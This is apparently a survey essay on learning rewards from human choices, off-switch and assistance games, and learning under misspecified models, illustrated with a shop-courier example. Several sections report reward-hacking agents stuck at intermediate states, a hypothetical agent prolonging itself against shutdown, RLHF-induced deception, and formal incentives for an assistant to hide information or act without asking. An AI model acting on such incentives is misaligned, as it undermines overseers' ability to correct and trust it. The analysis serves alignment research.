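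The learner recovered the same reward function from both. With paths of length three, it needed about 15,000 choices, more than any shop owner would make, to bring the root mean square error over the grid squares down to 0.1. The true rewards ran from 0 to 1. The learner was estimating 50 numbers, a reward and a value for each square, so it used about 300 choices per number.

Marklund and Van Roy had made the task harder by removing all pairs that end in the same square. Learning was faster when they kept only those pairs. The difference was greatest when they multiplied the first person's values by up to 8, which otherwise slowed learning considerably. Large differences in V make most choices nearly certain, so the choices reveal little about small differences in r.

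The simulated people chose by exactly the rule the learner assumed. The experiment therefore shows that the learner can separate goals from beliefs when choices follow that rule, but it provides no evidence that real people choose this way.

### Which score do people use?

Marklund and Van Roy also work out what happens when the agent assumes the wrong score. The table gives their results on whether an agent with unlimited data learns a reward that matches the person's goals. In the two rows for cumulative advantage, the agent knows the true transition probabilities.

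| The person chooses by | Agent assumes partial return | Agent assumes cumulative advantage | Agent assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption, but it fails if people choose by cumulative advantage and have false beliefs. Such people judge a move by what they expect it to lead to, even after seeing what happened. Someone who thinks the row of cells wraps around would fully approve of a step left from the first cell, although the recording shows the robot bumping into the wall. Under bootstrapped return, the person judges where the robot ended up, and Marklund and Van Roy's guarantee depends on people judging this way.

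Of the models of how people choose, partial return has the strongest evidence against it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a study in which Knox and colleagues found that cumulative advantage predicted human choices better than partial return did. (They use its negative, which they call regret.) This does not show that cumulative advantage is better than bootstrapped return, since the two often predict the same choices. *SP3O* (2026) places another model between partial return and cumulative advantage. That model requires people to understand only how the world responds to the policy they are judging, but someone who is wrong about the walls does not understand even that.

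People's beliefs about the agent also affect their choices. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is the better choice only if the car drives perfectly. In the paper's experiment, one group watched a video of a self-driving car handling traffic well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. All three groups then chose between faster and more cautious driving in fifteen pairs of clips.

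The people who had seen the crash leaned more towards caution than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. Each group had 46 people after exclusions, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence. The study supports the general claim that people choose partly based on the consequences they expect, but it does not identify a formula for how they do so.

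Dandekar and colleagues recommend correcting people's beliefs, for example by showing them what the agent can do before asking them to choose. Their simulations partly support this. An agent that acted at random half the time scored −7.36 when trained by a simulated labeler who knew about the randomness, and −8.45 when trained by one who assumed it drove perfectly. But when the agent acted at random only one time in ten, it scored higher with the labeler who assumed perfect driving (3.11 against 1.47).

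Another option is to give the agent a full description of how the person forms beliefs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) shows that the agent can then infer the person's goals up to a precisely defined ambiguity, which disappears for some kinds of belief. Someone still has to supply the description, whereas the bootstrapped-return method doesn't need one because it estimates V from the choices themselves.

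### Means mistaken for ends

Most reward learning still assumes that people choose by partial return. If they choose by bootstrapped return instead, the agent can go badly wrong even when all of the people's beliefs are true. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) opens with the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she prefers the taste, her assistant should cook more vegetables. If she dislikes vegetables but eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. An assistant that mistakes eating vegetables for her end, when it is only a means to health, will keep serving her food she dislikes.

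An example with three states shows how much harm this can do. The states are a common state worth 0, a means worth −1 and an end worth M. An agent that tries to leave the common state reaches the means with a small probability ε at each step. From the means it can stay or move on to the end, which always leads back to the common state.

Let M = 100 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. It collects a total reward of 99 over these 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best possible average. An agent that stays at the means gets −1 at every step, which is the worst possible.

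Now suppose the agent has learned every reward correctly except that it gives the means +1 instead of −1. It calculates that always moving on yields 101 in 102 steps, or 0.99 per step, while staying at the means yields 1 per step, so it stays there forever. Its true average reward is then −1, so an error of 2 in one reward, when the reward for the end is 100, makes the agent choose the worst policy instead of the best.

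This happens because the agent can reach the end only rarely but can occupy the means all the time. The error is also a natural one to make. If the common state has value 0, the means has a value of about 97 and the end about 99, because an agent at the means is one step from the end. Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward *conflates* reward and value if, up to scale and an added constant, it equals

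(1 − β) r + β V*

for some β above zero. With these numbers, a β of a little over 2 per cent is enough to make the agent stay at the means. They prove that, however small the degree of conflation, the agent ends up with an average reward of −1 if M is large enough and ε small enough.

They also prove that standard reward learning can produce the extreme case, β = 1. The person chooses by bootstrapped return, and the agent fits a partial-return model to unlimited data. Each comparison shows two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, directly or through a chain. The learned reward then equals V plus a constant. If the person's V is correct, the agent in the three-state example stays at the means whenever

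M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²)

For ε = 0.01, this is any M above 1.01. If M is lower, reaching the end is hardly worthwhile. With longer paths, the agent learns a mixture of reward and value.

A better response model alone would not fix this case. When two single steps start in the same state, the reward for that state cancels, so the choice depends only on the values of the two next states. An agent that assumed bootstrapped return would recover V from these comparisons but learn nothing about r. To learn about r, it would need longer paths, or paths that start in different states and end in the same one.

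Marklund and colleagues point to suggestive evidence from an earlier study in which agents played Atari games using rewards learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs a ladder to get a key, and completing the level ends the game. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, the agent paced back and forth below the window where a suspect was hiding. In both games, as in the three-state example, the agent can stay in the intermediate position indefinitely but can't return to the goal.

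The other cases are hypothetical. An AI therapist might keep a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder practicing short abstentions from a compulsion, because a cured patient would provide no further reward. An agent whose user wants it to shut down might receive learned reward for steps towards shutting down, and stay on to keep receiving it. These are plausible applications of the mechanism, but the theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example. The two games show that a similar failure can occur, but they don't measure how often it does.

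### A person who is still learning

A person can also be wrong about how much they will like something. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* models this case as a bandit problem shared by a person and a robot. In each round, the person suggests an arm, the robot pulls that arm or another, and only the person sees the reward. The robot has to infer from the suggestions which arm is best.

If the person already knows how good each arm is and suggests the best one most often, the robot can pull whichever arm the person has suggested most, and its total regret stays finite however long the game lasts. The same strategy can fail if the person is still learning. Someone who tries a better arm once, has bad luck and returns to a familiar one may never suggest the better arm again, and the robot will then keep pulling the worse arm. A robot that allows for learning can avoid this by making the person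 try every arm from time to time, but less often as the game goes on.

A person who learns badly alone can still be easy for a robot to help. For example, a person who follows the rule "win-stay, lose-shift" repeats an arm after a success and switches after a failure. Alone, this person keeps making mistakes at a constant rate. But each suggestion the person makes to the robot reveals whether the last pull succeeded, so the robot can learn as well as if it saw the rewards itself.

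In simulations with four arms and fifty rounds, the robot's help changed the total reward as follows:

| How the simulated person learns | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes the person already knows the arms |
|---|---|---|
| Best arm so far, with one random choice in ten | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| A confidence-bound rule used to model human behavior | +2.43 | +1.28 |
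| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The Gittins index is close to the best possible strategy, so the robot could hardly improve on it, and its imperfect training made the results slightly worse. For three of the other four learners, a robot that assumed the person already knew the arms' success rates did more harm than good. Its inferences were also poor. For three of the five learners, its posterior after five suggestions gave the true success rates a lower probability density than its prior had. All of these learners were simple programs, and it is an open question how well the results apply to people.

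Watching someone learn also reveals only some of their preferences. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider an observer who sees a person's actions but not the rewards. If the observer knows only that the person's average regret tends to zero, it can predict the best action by assuming that the person's last action was best. But no method can guarantee good estimates of how much the person values each option. For example, a person who settles on bananas acts the same way whether apples are nearly as good or much worse.

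An observer can recover a person's values if the person keeps making mistakes of a known kind, as Freedman and colleagues' unreliable teachers do. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this for a person whose reward estimates converge to the truth and who chooses each option with a probability that rises exponentially with its estimated reward.

### Inferring beliefs from behavior

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, tried to infer people's goals and mistakes together. They put a prior on a person's preferences, beliefs and tendency to give in to temptation, and updated it from the person's movements. In one case, someone takes a long route to a vegetarian café in a neighborhood where the noodle shop is closed. The person may be avoiding a doughnut shop on the direct route, or may have wanted noodles without knowing the shop was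 closed.

The posterior therefore links beliefs to preferences. The route is evidence that the person likes noodles if they were sure the noodle shop was open, but it provides no information about noodles if they knew it was closed. Forty people wrote explanations of this route, and their three most common kinds of explanation were also the three that the model rated highest. This shows that the model's inferences are somewhat like people's, but not that it infers preferences correctly.

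Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, separated people's goals from their beliefs about the environment by first watching them perform tasks with known goals. If the goal is known, an odd action is evidence about what the person thinks the action will do. One task isn't enough, because a person who believed that every action leads straight to the goal might do anything. Several tasks narrow the possibilities, because the same beliefs have to explain the person's behavior in all of them. A program can then use the estimated beliefs to infer unknown goals. The known goals are needed because behavior alone does not generally determine both what people want and how they go wrong.

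Twelve people tested the method by playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. The program found that their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. It then replaced each action with the one that would make the real game produce the movement the player seemed to expect. The players' rate of successful landings rose significantly. On a scale of 1 to 7, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

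Reddy and colleagues learned from players' actions. They needed tasks with known goals because a player who crashes may have wanted to land. Marklund and Van Roy argue that choices between recorded paths may require weaker assumptions, because the recordings show outcomes as well as actions. A player who knows nothing about gravity can still watch two complete flights and prefer the one that lands between the flags. If the recordings stop in mid-air, the player has to guess which spacecraft will land safely, so mistaken beliefs about gravity affect the choice again.

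## Who should decide when the person and the agent know different things?

The shop's program can let the owner decide by proposing a courier and going ahead only if she agrees. The simplest model of this arrangement assumes that she knows exactly what the proposed action is worth to her.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from the worry that a machine with a fixed goal will disable its off switch, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. In the paper's model, a robot is considering an action worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. Both receive the same reward. The robot can act at once, for a reward of U, or switch itself off, for a reward of 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Acting at once stands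 for every way of bypassing the person, including disabling the switch.

A rational person lets the robot proceed only if U is positive, so waiting yields U or 0, whichever is greater. Without waiting, the robot can do no better than the greater of E[U] and 0. The difference is never negative:

gain from waiting = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0) ≥ 0

Suppose the program could move all the shop's parcels to a new courier. It assigns probability 0.7 to the move being worth +6 to the owner and 0.3 to its being worth −4. Moving the parcels without asking has an expected value of 3.0. Waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, because the owner will stop a bad move. The gain of 1.2 is the expected loss avoided, 0.3 × 4. It is also the most the program should give up to learn U before it acts, which decision theorists call the value of information. If the program were 99 per cent sure that the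 move was good, the gain would shrink to 0.04, and if it were certain, there would be no gain.

Waiting helps only because the person's choice depends on U. If lightning operated the switch, the expected payoff from waiting would be between 0 and E[U], no better than the best the robot could do alone.

People also make mistakes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, work out the value of waiting for any belief about U and any rate of error. If the person decides correctly with probability r₊ when the action is good and r₋ when it is bad, that value is

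P(U ≥ 0) · r₊ · E[U | U ≥ 0] + P(U < 0) · (1 − r₋) · E[U | U < 0]

(Their theorem has r₋ where it should have 1 − r₋, but the proof uses the correct term.) If the owner is equally reliable in both cases, the program should wait only if she is right more than 78 per cent of the time. A program that is 99 per cent sure of its plan should wait only if she is right more than 99.3 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

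Designers could make a robot wait more often by exaggerating its uncertainty, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes it less useful. In their simulations, the robot did best when its uncertainty matched the true posterior. Ignoring uncertainty is also a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes simulations of robots that learned a person's utility function from thirty error-prone choices. Across 1,000 runs, a robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred to the person, while robots that kept even a rough posterior sometimes did.

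### The file-deletion game

The person may know less about the world than the agent does. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), each sees only part of the situation. The agent can still act, wait or shut down, and both still receive the same payoff.

In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained some code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which one. The four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

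| Person's system | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person has to decide from the version number alone. The average payoff is −1 on 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 on 2.0, so she agrees. Overall, the expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

Suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits for the person's decision only when the code is modern. The person still refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, which is the best the two can achieve. The payoff improves only because the assistant now runs legacy code on 1.0, which suits the person's system but which she would have refused for fear of a crash. On 2.0 she would have agreed to the legacy code anyway, so the assistant never overrides a correct refusal.

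The advantage of acting alone disappears if the assistant can tell the person which type of code it has. She can then decide with all the facts, and the payoff rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. An assistant that talks to its user could easily do this, so the example is more convincing when the machine's knowledge is too extensive or too technical to pass on.

Garber and colleagues also prove that if the assistant's observations add nothing about the situation to what the person's observations already show, there is an optimal way to play in which the assistant always waits. The original off-switch game is a special case of this result. If instead the person's observations add nothing to the assistant's, there is an optimal way to play in which the assistant never waits.

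Knowing more about the environment is not enough to put an assistant in that position, because the "situation" includes the person's preferences. An agent in the bandit alignment problem could learn φ perfectly and still benefit from the owner's judgement, as long as it was unsure of θ.

### More information, less deference

Garber and colleagues show that, between these two extremes, a better-informed person can get less say. In a second version of the game, the operating system is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 and the code is type A or B, with all six combinations equally likely.

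| Person's system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, she refuses on 1.0 and 1.1 and agrees on 2.0. The assistant does best to wait with both types of code, for an expected payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, she does best to agree on 1.1 as well, because code B gains more there than code A loses. But this makes her a worse judge of code A, since she now accepts it on 1.1, where it does harm, and still refuses it on 1.0, where it would help. Averaged over the three systems, the value of waiting with code A falls from 1 to 1/3, which is less than the 2/3 from running it without asking. The assistant therefore runs code A without asking and waits only with code B, and the expected payoff rises to 4/3.

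The person is better off despite having less control. Garber and colleagues prove that extra information for either party never lowers the payoff when both play optimally. But extra information can lower the payoff if the person decides only from her own observations and ignores what the assistant's request implies. Laboratory studies of games suggest that many people reason roughly this way when they have had no chance to coordinate.

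Better communication can also reduce deference. In another example, the assistant has three possible observations, two of them rare. If it can't send messages, it always waits. With two possible messages, it uses them to tell the rare cases apart and acts alone in the common one, so the probability of waiting can be arbitrarily close to zero. With three, it can report everything and can go back to always waiting. The expected payoff rises from 7.5 with no messages to 9.75 with two and 10.25 with three. Designers who measure safety by how often a system defers would count the move from no messages to two as a setback, although it provides most of the improvement in payoff.

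### When a request is a warning

A person can also make the opposite mistake and approve something that the machine knows to be harmful. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot about to lift an item from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show whether the shelf bracket is sound, which the operator can't see. Only she knows how much she minds accidents. Knowledge would be split in much the same way between the shop's owner, who knows θ, and a program that has already learned φ.

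For this operator, a lift is worth +430 on average if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is failing. She gives a failing bracket a probability of 0.3, so the average is

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49

If she treats a request for approval as routine, she will approve it. Each request also carries a penalty of 100. The robot therefore has no reason to ask, even when it knows the bracket is failing, and it drops the load.

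The outcome changes if both understand that the robot asks only when the bracket is failing, because the operator then takes the request as a warning and stops the lift. The robot thinks its operator is equally likely to have these preferences or to be content with the lift either way. Compared with never asking, this understanding improves the average result per lift by 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96. The operator's initial estimate of the danger no longer affects whether asking is worthwhile. The robot should ask about a failing bracket whenever it thinks there is at least a 12 per cent chance that its operator would want to stop.

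In the file-deletion game, the payoff was 7/4 whether or not the person understood what the assistant's request implied, but here the payoff depends on her understanding. If the robot asked before every lift, its requests would give her no warning, so a rule that requires approval for everything could make each approval less useful.

### Why a helpful assistant might hide something

A machine that shares a person's goals usually gains by keeping her informed. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant installing software on a remote machine, where the installation succeeds half the time. The person decides whether to run an experiment, worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without an error log, running it has an expected value of −0.5, so she does nothing. With a log, she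 runs it only after a success and expects 0.5, so the best assistant switches logging on. Training from human feedback can have the opposite effect, producing deceptive behavior when people see only part of what happens. A Berkeley thesis, *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, describes how this happens and links these results to the off-switch results.

Emmons and colleagues extend the assistance game to worlds that neither player sees completely. They find three incentives for the assistant to choose an action that leaves the person with less information than another action with the same effect on the world.

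One reason for an assistant to hide information is that doing so can convey what it knows. Suppose a program has four versions and only one is compatible with the person's other software. The assistant knows which one, but can only remove entries from the list she sees. She picks the right version a quarter of the time from the full list, and always picks it if the assistant removes the three incompatible ones. This incentive disappears if the assistant knows nothing that the person doesn't, or if it can tell her which version is compatible.

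The example seems to contradict a standard theorem that free information never hurts a single decision maker, but Emmons and colleagues show that the two are consistent when the assistant's whole policy is considered. A person who knows that the assistant removes incompatible versions learns from the shortened list which ones are compatible. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy, taken as a whole, withholds no information in this sense. The theorem therefore still holds with two parties, but the person has to know the assistant's policy to get the full benefit.

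The assistant may also hide facts to find out what the person wants. In another example, she has to choose between two computers, both with ordinary processors. She has a weak preference between processor brands and a strong one about whether a computer is built for graphics processors, but this choice reveals only the weak preference. If the assistant makes one computer look like a graphics machine, her choice reveals the strong preference, which the assistant can use when it later has to choose for her. Her preferences stay the same and the assistant gets a more informative answer, so this doesn't rig the learning. She may still object to being shown a false description.

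This incentive disappears if the person plays optimally, since her choice between the two ordinary machines could be a code for what she wants. Emmons and colleagues consider that implausible unless she and the assistant have agreed on the code. A more practical remedy is to let her state her preference directly, as with the queries in the bandit alignment problem. With unlimited free communication in both directions, the assistant doesn't need to hide anything for either of these purposes.

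The remaining incentive comes from human error and can arise even when neither party has private information. Suppose one of two command options is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The manual shows which option is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. The person chooses by the same kind of rule as Freedman and colleagues' teachers, with β = 1, so she errs more often when the difference in value is small. With the summary, she compares an average of 4 with 0, errs 1.8 per cent of the time and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, she errs 13.5 per cent of the time, mostly when the better option is worth only 1, and gets 3.86 on average, so the assistant gives her the summary. The gain is tiny and depends on the assumed rule for errors, so it would be a weak reason for withholding a manual from a real person.

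Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products. Each had one attribute she could see and another that only the assistant might see. The assistant could hide products from her. When it had no private information, each additional product it hid lowered the payoff. The more private information it had, the more products it was worth hiding, up to the point where hiding more would have wasted too much of what she knew. When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best to hide all but one product and so make the choice for her.

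### One reward, one prior and free feedback

All these models assume that the person and the machine have the same reward. Garber and colleagues warn that a payoff function may leave out some of what a person cares about. For example, the person in the file-deletion game might dislike having code run without her permission. If each such run bothers her by an amount d, the policy of acting alone on legacy code is worth 7/4 − d/2 to her. Once d exceeds 3/2, always waiting is better for her, but an assistant whose reward omits d will still act alone.

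The off-switch games of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and of Garber and colleagues also assume that getting feedback doesn't reduce the reward. In the courier example, the program would stop consulting the owner if asking her reduced the reward by more than 1.2. Benavoli and colleagues show that a robot with no uncertainty about the person's utility never defers if communication reduces the reward at all, even if the person is perfectly rational. Tong includes this reduction from the start, as do Jeon and Van Roy.

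The models also assume that both parties start from the same known prior, which Benavoli and colleagues consider unlikely in real applications. Suppose the person in the first file-deletion game believes that 80 per cent of code is legacy code, when the true figure is half. If she judges by her own average, she will approve the code on either version. Her approval then provides no check, and the best achievable payoff falls from 7/4 to 1/2. But if she knows that the assistant asks only about modern code, she will refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0 whatever her prior, and the payoff returns to 7/4.

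Such an understanding protects against a wrong prior, but the two parties first have to establish it. Garber and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies is NP-hard even in their one-round game, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. In the game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, the players learn to signal through repeated play, but only the person has private information, so the assistant never has to learn to warn her.

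## In what sense can the agent never know the environment fully?

Jeon and Van Roy argue that no agent will ever fully identify the real environment, so they reject the assumption that it is known. They could be right for several reasons. A courier's on-time rate may have endless decimal places, so the agent can never learn it exactly. Some facts may be discoverable only by making an irreversible mistake. The agent's prior may give the truth no probability, or the world may contain more than the agent can store. Jeon and Van Roy's model includes only the first of these reasons, which matters least.

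### Endless decimal places

The *entropy* of an unknown is the average amount of information it takes to identify it. For a fair coin toss, this is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. An on-time rate can be any number between 0 and 1, so identifying it exactly takes infinitely many digits, and its entropy is infinite. A parcel or an answer has only two possible results and provides at most 0.69 nats, so the agent never finishes learning. Jeon and Van Roy consider this crucial because they think it captures the limitless complexity of the world.

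The agent learns rather little in any finite time. With 16 couriers, 16 questions and a million steps, Jeon and Van Roy's bound of |A| ln(4T) limits the total information to about 490 nats.

The proof rounds every parameter to a grid with spacing ε. It takes at most |A| ln(1/ε) nats to specify all the rounded values. Rounding discards the fine detail, but a single step can reveal very little of that detail, since couriers with rates of 0.8700 and 0.8704 produce almost the same deliveries. Jeon and Van Roy show that each step reveals at most 2ε² ln(1/ε²) nats of it. Therefore

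information from T steps ≤ |A| ln(1/ε) + 2Tε² ln(1/ε²)

A finer grid increases the first term and decreases the second. Setting ε² = 1/(4T) gives a total of ½(|A| + 1) ln(4T), which is below |A| ln(4T). (The printed proof sets ε to 1/(4T), evidently a slip, because the next line does not follow from it.) For a million steps, the grid spacing is 1/2,000 and the total is about 250 nats, half the stated bound. An agent that divided its million steps equally among the 32 actions would learn only about 150 nats.

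The agent's remaining uncertainty also matters less and less. Van Hee's convergence result implies that the posterior for any action the agent keeps trying converges to the true value. After 10,000 parcels with a courier whose rate is 0.9, the posterior's standard deviation is 0.003. An error of that size in φ changes the expected reward by at most 0.003 per parcel, and it affects the program's choice only if another courier is almost equally good. Learning φ to one more decimal place would take about a hundred times as many parcels and be worth a tenth as much as the previous decimal place.

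An agent can fail to finish exploring even when the entropy is tiny, although Jeon and Van Roy argue that without infinite entropy it might finish after a finite time. If a coin lands heads with a probability of either 0.7 or 0.3, its bias has an entropy of at most 0.69 nats, yet after any number of tosses the agent still gives both values some probability. Entropy measures how long it takes to describe an unknown, which has little to do with how much harm comes from not knowing it.

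### Mistakes that nobody can undo

An agent can be unable to learn even 0.69 nats of information about its environment without risking ruin. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two actions, a and b. Action a earns 1 at every step, while action b moves the agent to a state where it earns 0 forever. In a second possible environment, the actions are swapped. If both environments are equally likely, every policy has a 50% chance of picking the fatal action first, so the expected regret over a million steps is about 500,000. The agent learns which environment it is in after one step, but half the time it is already stuck earning 0 and can't use that knowledge.

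Kosoy calls a state like this a *trap*. The bandit alignment problem has no traps, because the agent's actions in a bandit don't change the situation it faces next. A real shop can fall into a trap, for example by losing its license or its best customer.

Most reinforcement learning theory avoids the difficulty by assuming that the environment has no traps, or by dividing time into episodes and ignoring lasting damage from earlier ones. Kosoy points out that algorithms with such guarantees eventually enter every trap they encounter. The convergence result for posteriors doesn't protect the agent either, because it requires the agent to keep trying everything, which is unsafe when there are traps.

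Kosoy's remedy is an adviser. In each round, the agent either acts or delegates, in which case the adviser acts in its place and the agent sees both the adviser's action and what follows. The adviser has to meet two conditions in every state:

- The adviser never takes an action that destroys long-run value.
- The adviser takes an action that is best in the long run with a probability of more than some fixed ε.

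An adviser can meet these conditions without being very competent. In a bandit, where every action is safe, an adviser who picks arms at random meets them if ε is small enough. An agent that always delegated to the adviser could therefore do badly.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and how the adviser behaves in it. From time to time it chooses a new policy by drawing a hypothesis from its posterior, much as in Thompson sampling. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action must be safe, since the adviser takes only safe actions. Otherwise the agent delegates to the adviser. It also removes any hypothesis whose probability has become very small.

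In the example with two actions, the adviser would never take a in one environment or b in the other, so the agent delegates in the first round. The agent sees which action the adviser takes and learns which environment it is in, without losing anything.

Let H be the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Kosoy proves that the total regret grows no faster than H^(3/4) and that, with high probability, the number of delegations grows no faster than H^(1/4). Making the horizon 10,000 times longer multiplies the bound on regret by 1,000 and the bound on delegations by only 10. The average loss per step tends to zero as the horizon grows, which is impossible without the adviser.

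The theorem assumes a known reward function and finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and the designer has to tune the algorithm to the horizon. A more serious limitation is that the adviser must already know how to avoid traps. Kosoy observes that someone has this knowledge for any task that a person can perform. But Jeon and Van Roy want agents that learn things nobody knows, and no adviser is qualified for that. If an adviser takes one fatal action by mistake, the agent may also discard the hypothesis that the action is fatal.

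### A truth that the prior excludes

Kosoy's theorem also assumes that the agent's list of possible environments includes the true one. If it doesn't, the true environment has a prior probability of zero, which Bayesian updating can never raise. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that, under certain conditions, the posterior then concentrates on the allowed distributions closest to the truth, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is the average amount by which the log-probability of the data under the truth exceeds their log-probability under the alternative.

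This kind of closeness can differ from the kind that matters for a decision. Suppose a courier's true rate is 0.8, but the program allows only 0.55 and 0.99, with equal prior probability. Although 0.99 is nearer to the truth, it makes late parcels almost impossible, so each late parcel counts heavily against it. After 16 parcels on time and 4 late, the odds are about 340 to 1 in favor of 0.55. If another courier has a known rate of 0.7, the program will switch to that worse courier while assigning a probability near 1 to that courier being better.

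A flat prior over all rates prevents this mistake, but more flexible models are not always safer. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated data in which half the points scattered around a flat line and the other half lay exactly on it. Their model included the flat line and increasingly complicated alternatives, but wrongly assumed the same amount of noise at every point. As the data accumulated, the posterior moved away from the flat line to more and more complicated models, which predicted badly. When the noise was the same at every point, ordinary Bayesian updating worked very well.

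To repair this failure, they raise the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the prior. With η = ½, eight punctual parcels would count as four. Their method chooses η from the data. It made much better predictions when the model was wrong and hardly worse ones when it was right. They say it is still unclear how often real data cause the same failure.

A further difficulty is that an agent's actions affect which wrong belief fits best. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) studies agents that update by Bayes' rule and act on a mistaken model. It proves that if the agents' behavior settles, each agent does what is best given its belief, and that belief is the best fit to the data that the behavior produces.

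Suppose the shop's courier A gets slower as it gets busier, so that its on-time rate is 0.9 − 0.4s, where s is its share of the day's parcels. Courier B always delivers 60 per cent on time. The program treats A's rate as fixed. If it sends everything with A, it measures a rate of 0.5 and starts to shift parcels to B. If it sends only a few parcels with A, it measures a rate near 0.9 and starts to shift parcels to A. As long as it keeps using A, it can settle only where A's estimated rate is 0.6, for instance by giving A three-quarters of the parcels every day. Then 60 per cent of all parcels arrive on time, the same as if it had used only B. Giving A 37.5 per cent of the parcels would raise this to almost 66 per cent. More data won't correct the program, because 0.6 is an accurate estimate of the rate it measures.

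A designer could catch this by checking whether A's rate varies with its load, but no set of checks is complete. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) points out that nobody can be sure a model is right, though a test can show that it is wrong.

### Sets of probabilities

One response is to use less specific hypotheses. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) assigns each arm a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For example, a hypothesis might be that courier A delivers between 50 and 90 per cent of its parcels on time and that courier B delivers 60 per cent. This is true of the overloaded courier even though it leaves out load.

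In each round, the learner picks an arm, and an adversary then picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that arm. The adversary stands for everything the hypothesis leaves out. An arm's value is its expected reward under the worst allowed distribution:

v(x) = min over P in h(x) of E_P[ r(x, y) ]

Here h(x) is the set of distributions for arm x, and y is the outcome. Regret compares the learner's total reward with T times the highest such value. In the example, A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0.6, so a learner with low regret gets at least 60 per cent of parcels delivered on time in the long run. The mistaken program also achieved 60 per cent, so the guarantee adds nothing in this case, and it does not ensure the 66 per cent that a better model would achieve. The guarantee is valuable because it holds however A's performance varies within its range, including in ways that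 would cause an ordinary Bayesian to make much worse mistakes.

Kosoy proved regret bounds for a class of such problems but left open how much computation the learner needs. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a learner that runs in polynomial time and has regret of order √T, the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors. It works when each hypothesis fixes certain linear combinations of the average outcomes and leaves the rest free within a ball. Several small generalizations of this case are NP-hard.

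The simpler of their two learners shows how an agent can learn a set. It keeps a region of average outcomes that it considers possible, which starts small. It pulls one arm for a long block of rounds and averages the outcomes. If the average lies outside the region, it enlarges the region to include it. The learner never discovers freedom that the adversary doesn't use, but this doesn't increase regret, which depends only on what the adversary actually does. Over T rounds, with blocks of T^(2/3) rounds (10,000 when T is a million), the regret is of order T^(2/3).

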